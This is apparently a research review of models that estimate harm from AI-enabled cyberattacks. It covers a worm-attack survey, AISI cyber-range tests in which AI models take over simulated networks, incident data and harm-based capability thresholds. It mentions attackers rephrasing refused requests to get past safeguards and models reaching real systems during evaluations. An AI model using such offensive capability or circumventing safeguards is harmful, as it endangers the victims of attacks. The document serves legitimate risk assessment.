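The next table shows the baseline estimates, with capability split into exploits and everything else. Each cell gives the median estimates of the authors, the experts and the superforecasters, in that order.

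| Attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% | 99%, 90%, 99% |
| Lone professional | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 8%, 0%, 7% | 85%, 85%, 99% |
| Team of ten | 6%, 1%, 25% | 33%, 5%, 50% | 4%, 60%, 90% |
| State with 100 hackers | 33%, 27%, 70% | 100%, 55%, 95% | 4%, 57%, 18% |
| State with 1,000 hackers | 95%, 94%, 95% | 100%, 98%, 99% | 3%, 35%, 5% |

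Everyone expects some hobbyists and lone professionals to be willing to release a destructive worm, since there are about a million hobbyists and 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals. Estimates differ for the other three levels. The paper argues that organised criminals avoid worms because worms attract too much attention. A Ukrainian group built a huge worm called Conficker in 2008 but never used it for a major attack, for fear of prosecution. North Korea, at the fourth level, has earned far more from targeted thefts than from its WannaCry worm, which brought in about $250,000. The most capable states risk hitting themselves and their allies, as Russia did with NotPetya. Yet the median expert put these states' willingness at 35%, more than ten times the paper's figure.

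Respondents also disagreed about the skill of teams of ten and of states such as North Korea and Iran. Some experts gave the states a 1% to 5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while several others put the chance above 50%.

Halstead and Righetti write that the three groups broadly agree on the size of the risk. The groups' simulated ranges overlap, but each spans a factor of 10 to 100. Multiplying the medians by hand shows larger differences in the yearly chance of an attack.

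| | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | 38% | 26% |
| All attackers have elite exploits | 15% | 56% | 60% |

The second row goes further than the hypothetical by showing the most that AI could add if it helped only with exploits. For the survey respondents, the report assumes damage of $1 billion to $150 billion per attack, with a midpoint of about $12 billion on a logarithmic scale. At that midpoint, the increases amount to roughly $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion a year, within the published range of $1 billion to $10 billion. Elsewhere the report gives $10 billion as the lower limit for damage, which would triple all three results.

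The three groups' totals are similar, but they attribute the increase to different attackers. Hobbyists and lone professionals account for about two-thirds of it in the authors' median estimates, teams of ten for nearly three-quarters in the superforecasters', and states at the level of North Korea for about four-fifths in the experts'. The median expert gave lone professionals a 0% chance of doing the rest of the work, which implies that elite exploits alone would not make the hackers in the hypothetical dangerous.

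The model also handles large groups awkwardly, because it treats everyone at a given level as equally able and records only whether at least one person is willing, not how many are. Suppose a lone professional has a 2% chance of being able to build a worm with AI (25% for the exploit times the authors' 8% for the rest). The chance of an attack is then 2% if one such person is willing, but 64% if 50 are willing and their chances are independent. The authors acknowledge that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

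### Asking for the total

The survey was run with the Forecasting Research Institute, and 21 of the 33 people invited answered the first wave in July and August 2025. Thirteen were superforecasters and eight were cybersecurity experts, two of whom completed a shorter version. Seventeen people, including only four experts, answered the second wave in December and January. The capability and willingness estimates come from the second wave, so the experts' medians in the model are based on four people's answers. The direct estimates come from the first wave.

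| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with the AI capability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the AI capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The experts' estimate of the chance of a $10 billion attack rises about 3.5-fold, and the superforecasters' estimate rises threefold. From the baseline answers to this question, the authors calculated the expected damage from the first major attack, assuming it would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. They got $2.4 billion a year for the experts (90% range $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million for the superforecasters ($110 million to $7.8 billion). Both figures are fairly close to the historical record, in which two attacks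 between 2009 and 2025 imply a yearly chance of about 13% and average damage of around $1 billion a year.

The estimates of total damage are much harder to reconcile with that record, since even their baselines are at least ten times as high. Smaller worms are unlikely to explain the gap because most of the harm from worms comes from the few largest. Extreme outcomes explain more of it. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total, whereas damage in the model is at most about $150 billion. Respondents could correct the totals calculated from their answers, so they apparently meant them.

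Halstead and Righetti find these baselines implausible and put more weight on their other estimates. The relative increase may still be informative if respondents exaggerated both totals by a similar factor. A two- to fivefold rise from the historical average of $1 billion would add $1 billion to $4 billion a year, which is consistent with the model's result. The medians, taken at face value, imply an extra $52 billion for the experts and $23 billion for the superforecasters.

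The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence because they were not independent. Mostly the same people supplied both sets of estimates. They had all read a 16-page summary of the report that left out the authors' probabilities, and some of the experts had commented on earlier drafts. The authors also moved their own estimates for the skill of teams of ten and mid-level states towards the survey's results. Respondents never discussed their answers with one another, so it is unclear whether they disagreed about states because they had different evidence or because they read the question differently.

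### Safeguards and early access for defenders

Respondents also compared the default, in which anyone can download an unprotected model, with two other policies. In one, developers keep the model on their own servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits and protect it against jailbreaks. In the other, only four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers get an unrestricted version for the first four months, while the public can use a protected one. After that, anyone can download the model without safeguards.

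The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion attack, but some respondents expected only a small effect. Respondents said safeguards would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals. More skilled attackers might get around them, or steal the model and sell exploits to others. By the paper's median estimates, safeguards would address most of the uplift, but they would address much less if the experts are right that states are the main danger.

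Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough for defenders to find and fix the important flaws. The authors estimate that 90% of users of popular software install a fix between two weeks and three months after its release, so a four-month head start would leave one to three and a half months to find a flaw and write the fix. Defenders gain a more lasting advantage when software companies use AI to check new products before selling them, but the authors expect this to take effect only after 6 to 12 months. Some respondents also argued that releasing the unprotected model afterwards would cancel much of the benefit.

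Defenders may get a head start even without such a policy. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, openly available models trail the best proprietary ones by four to eight months. That delay helps defenders only if developers give them access to the proprietary models' full abilities in the meantime.

### Claude Mythos

When the survey took place, AI models were already good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits for them. According to the report's summary, the median expert expected AI to reach the hypothetical capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. The main text gives these dates as 2032 and 2030. In April 2026, after the second wave had closed, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced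 two in several hundred attempts. CyberScoop reported that the UK institute called Mythos a "step up" after tests that included simulated networks.

In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS considers the discovery of unknown flaws the AI model's most significant advance. For the worm model, the improvement in writing exploits matters more, because that was the part AI could not yet do. One exploit from Anthropic's tests met three of the four criteria for an elite exploit. It failed the fourth because the software it attacked, FreeBSD, runs on too few machines. These results came from expert teams with large computing budgets, so they don't show what a lone hacker could do in three months.

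When the paper was published, Halstead and Righetti wrote that the forecasts of 2029 and 2031 "now appear conservative". They did not think AI had met their definition, because Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations and had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards. But they found it "difficult to rule out" that an equally capable, freely downloadable model would meet the definition.

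## Checking the cyber models against test networks and recorded attacks

AI has gained hacking abilities sooner than the forecasters in these studies expected. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run. Recorded attacks also increased in the autumn of 2026, but the available figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused or how much damage it did, so the risk models' damage estimates remain largely untested.

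### Simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI model has to attack without human help. Unlike a Cybench puzzle, which tests one skill at a time, a range also tests whether the model can link many steps and recover when one fails. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range that takes 32 steps from first exploring a small company network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it.

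Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

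| Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

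Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely, since chance could easily explain the difference between three successes and six. The change from The Last Ones to Zero Energy is much clearer, because Zero Energy is the harder range and the newest models never failed it.

AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In The Last Ones, AISI deliberately left a route for the AI model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the new range has stronger security controls and no such route, so the models had to find weaknesses that its designers had not intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI spent five months on the range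 and expected it to remain difficult for some time. AISI also considers the results consistent with OpenAI's own top-level cyber rating of both Astra models.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt at the harder range. A month later it had come close to completing The Last Ones, the easier range, so a high score there poorly predicted performance on the harder one. AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

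Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The test therefore shows little about how often the same models would get into a real company from outside, or whether they would go unnoticed.

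Other conditions could have made the task harder. The models had no internet access. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer possible ways in. AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

For SaferAI's models, the cost of the attacks may matter more than the success rate. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, a crew of ten people with about $1 million makes 200 attempts a year. If each attempt cost $168, the AI model's share of the work would cost about $34,000 a year.

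SaferAI's language model had estimated that the number of attempts would rise only to 250 a year with AI that solved both benchmarks. If cheap AI labour let each crew make 1,000 attempts instead, the hand-calculated damage would be $2.2 billion a year, not $555 million. Zero Energy doesn't show that crews could do this, since they would still have to choose victims, avoid the police and negotiate ransoms. But it suggests that SaferAI should re-examine the number of attempts, which its simulations never found to be the largest contributor to the added risk.

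### Which capability level applies now

The best models of December 2026 are well beyond SaferAI's level for late 2025, when the leading systems had solved only about half of Cybench's puzzles and found five of BountyBench's software flaws. They may not have reached SaferAI's top level, at which AI solves every task in both benchmarks. In AISI's collection of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved expert-level tasks 73% of the time, although no model could solve any of them before April 2025. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that such puzzles may soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

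Progress on puzzles puts the best models near the top level for the quantities that SaferAI linked to Cybench, but it doesn't establish their level on BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software and drives most of the modelled risk. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in another set based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the model still failed more than 60% of the challenges.

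A perfect score on BountyBench would also be hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses known software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. BountyBench also uses already reported flaws, so a model could score well on it without being as good at finding new ones. SaferAI's experts estimated what an attacker could do with AI that found such flaws through skill, so memorised answers would make the risk look higher than it is.

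The level also depends on which AI systems criminals can use. SaferAI assumed unrestricted access, which is more realistic for models that anyone can download than for protected ones. In August 2026, The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Downloadable models were about seven months behind the leaders on that range. SaferAI's late-2025 level was therefore roughly right in the summer of 2026 for criminals who relied on downloadable models. The top level is a better approximation for anyone who can get past the safeguards on the best models.

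If the seven-month gap persisted, downloadable models would match the April version of Mythos Preview around November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra around June 2027. AISI cautions that its earlier measurements of the gap don't predict whether downloadable models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also thinks its tests may slightly underestimate downloadable models because it didn't tune its setup for them.

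Zero Energy doesn't show whether AI has reached the capability in the worm model. Halstead and Righetti define that capability by what a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could achieve in three months with AI, whereas AISI tested AI models without people. The worm model also requires an exploit that works on more than 10 million systems, which isn't needed to break into one network. Still, the results make it look more likely than it did in the spring that the survey's forecasts of around 2030 are too late. AISI, which specialises in such measurements, also had to raise its own forecasts repeatedly during 2026.

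### How researchers estimate losses

To test a damage estimate, researchers need to know what attacks cost, but the best-known figures differ by a factor of 30. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

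*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the $500 billion as its baseline and describes how the researchers arrived at it. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of individual Americans, and data on worldwide cybersecurity spending. Such surveys include victims who never go to the police. But the researchers had to scale both surveys up to the whole world, so the result depends on how losses elsewhere compare with those in Britain and the United States.

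The two figures differ partly because most people who complain to the FBI are American. If the United States bore a quarter of the world's losses, roughly in line with its share of the world economy, its part of the $500 billion would be $125 billion, still more than seven times what victims reported. The global estimate also includes the cost of responding to attacks and defending against them, though it leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

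The total is a poor test of the risk models because it includes spending on defence. If companies respond to better AI by spending more on security, the total can rise even while criminals steal less. SaferAI's models include only ransoms, recovery and similar losses from successful attacks.

The modelled effects are also far too small to show up in the total. In the hand calculation for ransomware, the best AI of late 2025 adds about $140 million a year, which is 0.03% of the $500 billion global estimate and less than 1% of the losses reported to the FBI. The $1 billion to $10 billion a year that Halstead and Righetti attribute to worms would be 0.2% to 2% of the global estimate. Repeating the same survey every year would measure changes in losses better than their level, but it would still not detect a 0.03% increase.

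### The record of autumn 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers had issued fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

CyberScoop reported that on 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap downloadable models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it had also predicted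 that AI would increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

This fits SaferAI's models, which cover only familiar types of attack. But cheaper and more persistent attacks suggest a larger rise in attempts than SaferAI's language model estimated.

Figures from Japan also point to a large increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that rate, the October total would be about 1,600, at least eight times the monthly total in spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

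The eightfold rise in reports is too large to be random variation, but it doesn't measure damage. Reports can also rise faster than attacks, because one breach at a company that stores data for others can lead many of its clients to report, and wide publicity may encourage organisations to look for breaches they would otherwise have missed. Sixteen days is too short to show whether the higher rate will last.

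The security firm VulnCheck counts software flaws instead of attacks. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), more than 100,000 had been recorded by mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the steady 1.4% share applies to each year's new flaws, the number that attackers exploit has at least doubled, because 1.4% of the 2025 total is fewer than 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The number could rise further, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn. But most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and finding them lets software makers fix them. The count of recorded flaws therefore reflects the activity of defenders as well as the danger from attackers, and it does not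 measure losses.

### Why a simple comparison fails

Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, especially when the attack looks like an ordinary one. Developers can see misuse of models they run on their own servers, but not of models that people have downloaded. AI agents may make the evidence even less clear. In RAND's tests, one AI model used another model's progress on the same target, which would make it harder to work out which model had done what. An AI system may also cause a breach without anyone intending a crime. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026.

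Even proof that an attacker used AI would not establish uplift, because a group that used AI to write its messages might have carried out the same attack without it. Nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened over the same period without AI.

A company may discover a break-in months after it happened and take much longer to work out the cost. Losses from the attacks of October 2026 will therefore keep appearing in 2027, so a count made in December will be too low. Attackers also need time to adopt new tools, so the rise since September may reflect models released much earlier in the year.

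Safeguards can keep attackers from using a model's full tested ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks stopped could be lower than 91.5%, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request, or higher, because a long attack may need many requests to get through. If losses stay below SaferAI's estimate for AI that solves both benchmarks, it could be because few criminals have unrestricted access to such AI.

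Better defence would have a similar effect. SaferAI's models assume defences stay at their earlier level, but software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates. Losses could therefore be lower than predicted even if the models correctly estimate how much AI helps attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so he expects attacks to grow. If he is right, better defence will offset only part of the attackers' gains.

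### What a fair test would need

SaferAI's predicted ranges are so wide that a single year's losses could hardly show them to be wrong. For the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI, the 90% range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. Testing all nine scenarios would be more informative, because about eight of the nine true values should fall inside their 90% ranges if the ranges are well calibrated. But the nine tests would not be independent, because the same language model supplied most of the estimates and a single error could affect them all.

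Counting successful attacks would work better than adding up losses, which depend heavily on a few expensive cases. The hand calculation for ransomware implies 128 successful attacks a year without AI and about 268 with the best AI of late 2025. If attacks occur independently, a count of 128 would vary randomly by only about 22 in either direction. A doubling would therefore be easy to see, as long as someone counted the same kind of attack in the same way each year.

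That would require incident data much more detailed than the figures from Japan or the FBI. Investigators would have to record the victim's size, how the attackers got in, how far they got and whether they both stole and encrypted data. They would also need records of failed attempts, since a rise in successful attacks can come from more attempts or from a higher success rate. Insurers and companies that help victims recover hold some of this information, but their customers are not typical of all firms. A survey of a random sample of firms could correct for that, but it would have to be large to find enough victims.

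Researchers could isolate the effect of AI by comparing growth in attacks that AI should make much easier with growth in attacks that it should help little with. If both grew equally, a general crime wave or better reporting would be a more likely explanation than AI. This comparison is difficult with SaferAI's models because SaferAI left out attacks that it expected AI to help little with. The modellers would also have to state in advance which AI systems attackers could use, how good defences would be and how long to wait for late reports.

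Modellers could then use the results to adjust the risk model's inputs instead of passing or failing the whole model. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that modellers can update with new test results or incidents. These networks can also show how a change in one quantity affects another, if specialists can estimate the strength of the links.

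Some inputs could be tested without waiting for real victims. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside it. AISI could then estimate the chance of getting in separately from the chance of moving on afterwards, as SaferAI does. Adding a team of defenders would show how much they reduce those chances.

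## Working back from harm to a capability threshold

The cyber and biological models described so far start with what an AI system can do and estimate the resulting harm. A developer or regulator can set a capability threshold by running the same calculation backwards. They decide how much harm is tolerable, then find the capability and the release condition at which the estimated harm would exceed that level.

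For example, in the hand calculation for SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the best AI of late 2025 added about $142 million of damage a year, and AI that solves both benchmarks added about $451 million. If a regulator tolerated $200 million of added damage a year, the capability threshold would lie between those two levels of AI. A developer could release the stronger system only if its safeguards prevented at least 56% of the added damage. If the regulator tolerated only $100 million, the best AI of late 2025 would already be over the limit.

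The most ambitious attempt so far, published in July 2026, covered both cybercrime and biological attacks. It estimated that public access to one leading AI model would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. But its proposed cyber threshold was based on a test result rather than that estimate, and it could not propose one for biology.

### Informing a threshold without dictating releases

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three steps for working back from harm to a capability threshold. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. It then models the main routes from AI capabilities to that harm. Finally, it looks for the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit, and these become the capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)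 points out that any capability threshold already implies some tolerance for risk. The first step makes companies state that tolerance openly.

Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform capability thresholds but not decide releases by themselves. Their main reason is that the estimates are unreliable, because there are few past incidents and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their own systems, and governments, which know more about attackers. Capability tests give much more certain results. Letting estimates alone decide releases would also tempt companies to produce low ones, which is easy when most inputs are judgements. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate each step of an attack.

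Under their proposal, a company whose risk estimate exceeded the limit might have to inform its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of cancelling the release. It could also leave a capability threshold unchanged because it distrusted the estimate or valued the capability's benefits. This flexibility makes sense while estimates are poor, but it weakens one of the main arguments for risk thresholds, that a limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

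The limit is hard to choose. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators in different industries and countries accept yearly probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion. For harms that exist without AI, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes. They would measure it in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

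The estimated increase in risk from a model depends on the baseline. If each developer compares its model with its competitors' models, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still use inconsistent baselines.

### How the cyber estimate reaches $67.9 billion

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues look for minimum thresholds that all companies could share. They worry that a company with lenient thresholds pressures others to loosen theirs. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI added safeguards after GPT-5.5 crossed its cyber threshold, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

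The calculation follows the method of Murray and colleagues. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divides that sum among ten types of attack. For each type, it assumes that AI increases the number of attempts by a certain percentage, then multiplies the extra attempts by a success rate and an average loss. The table shows the result if the public could use an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview without safety filters.

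| Attack | Attempts per year now | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Loss per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
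| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four types of attack by elite groups | about 3,300 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million–$10 billion | $0.25 billion |

There are already 80 million phishing attempts a year, so a 20% increase would add 16 million. If 12% of these succeeded, there would be 1.92 million more victims, and at $10,000 each they would lose $19.2 billion. The losses from all ten types add up to $67.9 billion.

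Exposure here means the harm under a given release condition, relative to the estimated $67.9 billion a year under unfiltered public access. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5%. Anterola and colleagues guess that downloadable weights would double exposure and that safety filters would reduce it by about two-fifths. Limiting access to vetted users would leave less than 0.5%, or $320 million a year, and keeping the model inside the company would leave almost nothing.

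Cutting harm to 1.5% of its original level is hard. If GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's tests prevented the same share of harm, 8.5% would remain, or $5.8 billion a year. On these numbers, restricting access to vetted users would be enough unless exposure were more than about three times the guessed level. To check this, an auditor would need to know how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users bypass refusals, and how well the company protects its accounts and model weights.

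### Common and advanced attacks

The first four rows of the table, which cover common attacks by less skilled criminals, account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total. Their success rates don't depend on how well the AI model does in tests. Only the two 60% figures depend on test results, and they come from The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over in six of ten runs.

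A model that never completed that network would therefore still add $49.9 billion a year, and no test score would bring the total below $1 billion. When someone runs this calculation backwards, it yields no capability threshold at all. It does yield one if the common attacks are left aside. The remaining harm is

*$0.25 billion + $30 billion × share of runs completed*

which reaches $1 billion when the model completes 2.5% of its runs, or one in 40.

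The split also matters because the calculation ignores how AI helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues think that defenders' AI is most advanced against common attacks. Even if defenders' AI cancelled all the added harm from common attacks, the other attacks would add $18.25 billion a year. They also try a total of $100 billion for worldwide cybercrime, the bottom of the estimate's 90% range, which reduces the $67.9 billion to $13.6 billion. They conclude that the added harm from unfiltered public access would exceed $1 billion in all of these cases.

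### Which inputs are guesses

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their inputs are guesses, apart from the $500 billion and the 60% success rates. The guesses include the number of extra attempts and the exposure under each release condition. They chose the figures for the ten types to make the existing harm add up to $500 billion, so an overestimate for one type forces an underestimate for another. The large share of common attacks is therefore an assumption.

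The 60% is also doubtful because it measures how often an AI model took over a simulated network without defenders, not how often criminals succeed against real firms. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% when they instead multiply the success rates of the separate steps in SaferAI's ransomware scenario. They leave the sevenfold difference as an open question. With 8.4%, the advanced attacks would add about $2.8 billion a year instead of $18.25 billion. If cybercrime also cost $100 billion instead of $500 billion, they would add less than $0.6 billion. The conclusion about public access would then depend on the common attacks after all.

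Another choice makes the estimate too low. The calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, although existing criminals could use the same AI. Applying those rates to the existing attempts in the table's first six rows would add $96.5 billion a year, more than the original total.

### An annual total and a single incident

The $1 billion limit comes from a California law and applies to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a total for a whole year. Most of that total comes from losses far too small to trigger the law, such as the $10,000 each phishing victim loses.

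Only two of the ten types of attack, both in the table's last row, have an average loss above $1 billion. Together they would add 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or about one every 380 years. Attacks through software suppliers have an average loss of $500 million and would add about one successful attack every three years. Some of these could cause losses above $1 billion, but how many depends on how widely the losses vary, and the calculation includes only averages.

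Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion as a rough reference point and don't claim that any single attack would reach it. Setting a limit for single incidents would require a different model, one that estimates the probability of very large losses.

### A cyber floor that rests on a test

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold, or floor, for cyber that does not depend on any of these dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete The Last Ones from start to finish using at most 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The limit matters because models get further when they can use more tokens.

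No model from before 2026 had completed the network, so Anterola and colleagues regard the first complete run as a real change in ability. A rule such as "5% of runs" would invite disputes about why the figure should be 5%. The researchers would keep the floor even if the harm estimate changed. They use the estimate only to help explain why the new ability matters and which release conditions need scrutiny.

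This makes the floor easier for outsiders to check, but it also means nobody chose it to keep harm below a stated limit. To guard against a single lucky run, the floor would apply only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate were above zero. But with the type of interval that Anterola and colleagues specify, one success always puts the lower end above zero. For example, one complete run in ten gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

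The opposite error is also likely. Advanced attacks alone would add $1 billion if a model completed 2.5% of runs, but a model with that success rate would fail all of its first ten runs 78% of the time. A tester would need about 120 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

By December 2026, this floor no longer distinguished between the leading models, because two of them had taken over the much harder Zero Energy network in every completed run. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for finding unknown software flaws and for breaking into well-protected targets, but give an exact trigger only for the lowest level.

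### Why biology has no floor

For biology, Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and look for a test that could serve the same purpose as The Last Ones. It would have to be unsaturated (leading models don't already score near the maximum), validated by several organisations, and full-chain (covering the whole attack, not just one stage). No existing test meets all three conditions.

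| Candidate | Unsaturated | Validated | Full-chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes (best score about 52%) | Yes | No |
| Long written answers about biological threats | No | Yes | No |
| Test of designing genetic sequences | Yes | Only Anthropic has used it | No |
| Anthropic's trials with experts | Not applicable | Only Anthropic has run them | Nearly |

Even with a high score at one stage, the overall chance of success stays small if the laboratory stage is very unlikely to succeed. However, attackers have alternative routes at some stages, which raises their chance of success. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works. Laboratory automation may also weaken physical barriers that AI advice alone can't remove.

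The lack of past attacks is a further obstacle to setting a floor for biology, but it matters less than the lack of a test of the whole attack that outsiders can repeat, which cyber has. Anterola and colleagues point out that researchers can correct a wrong cyber estimate against data on breaches, whereas every number in a biological model comes from judgement. Righetti estimated deaths per year anyway, and the lack of attack data can't fully explain the missing floor, because the cyber floor doesn't use the harm estimate either.

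Anterola and colleagues describe what a future floor might look like. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor might apply if the simulation gave at least a 10% probability that AI would double the chance of success or more, which means the 90th percentile of the results would be at least a doubling. Most of the gain would have to come from the stages where physical obstacles or practical skill matter most.

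A doubling is a relative measure, though, and Koessler and colleagues recommend absolute measures. In Righetti's model, doubling biology PhDs' laboratory success rate would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic by three times as much as doubling science graduates' rate would.

### Networks that include defences

Anterola and colleagues reduce all of a developer's safeguards to one number for exposure and leave out improvements in victims' defences. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which can represent defences separately. Each quantity in the network is a node with several possible states, and a table of probabilities describes how other nodes affect it.

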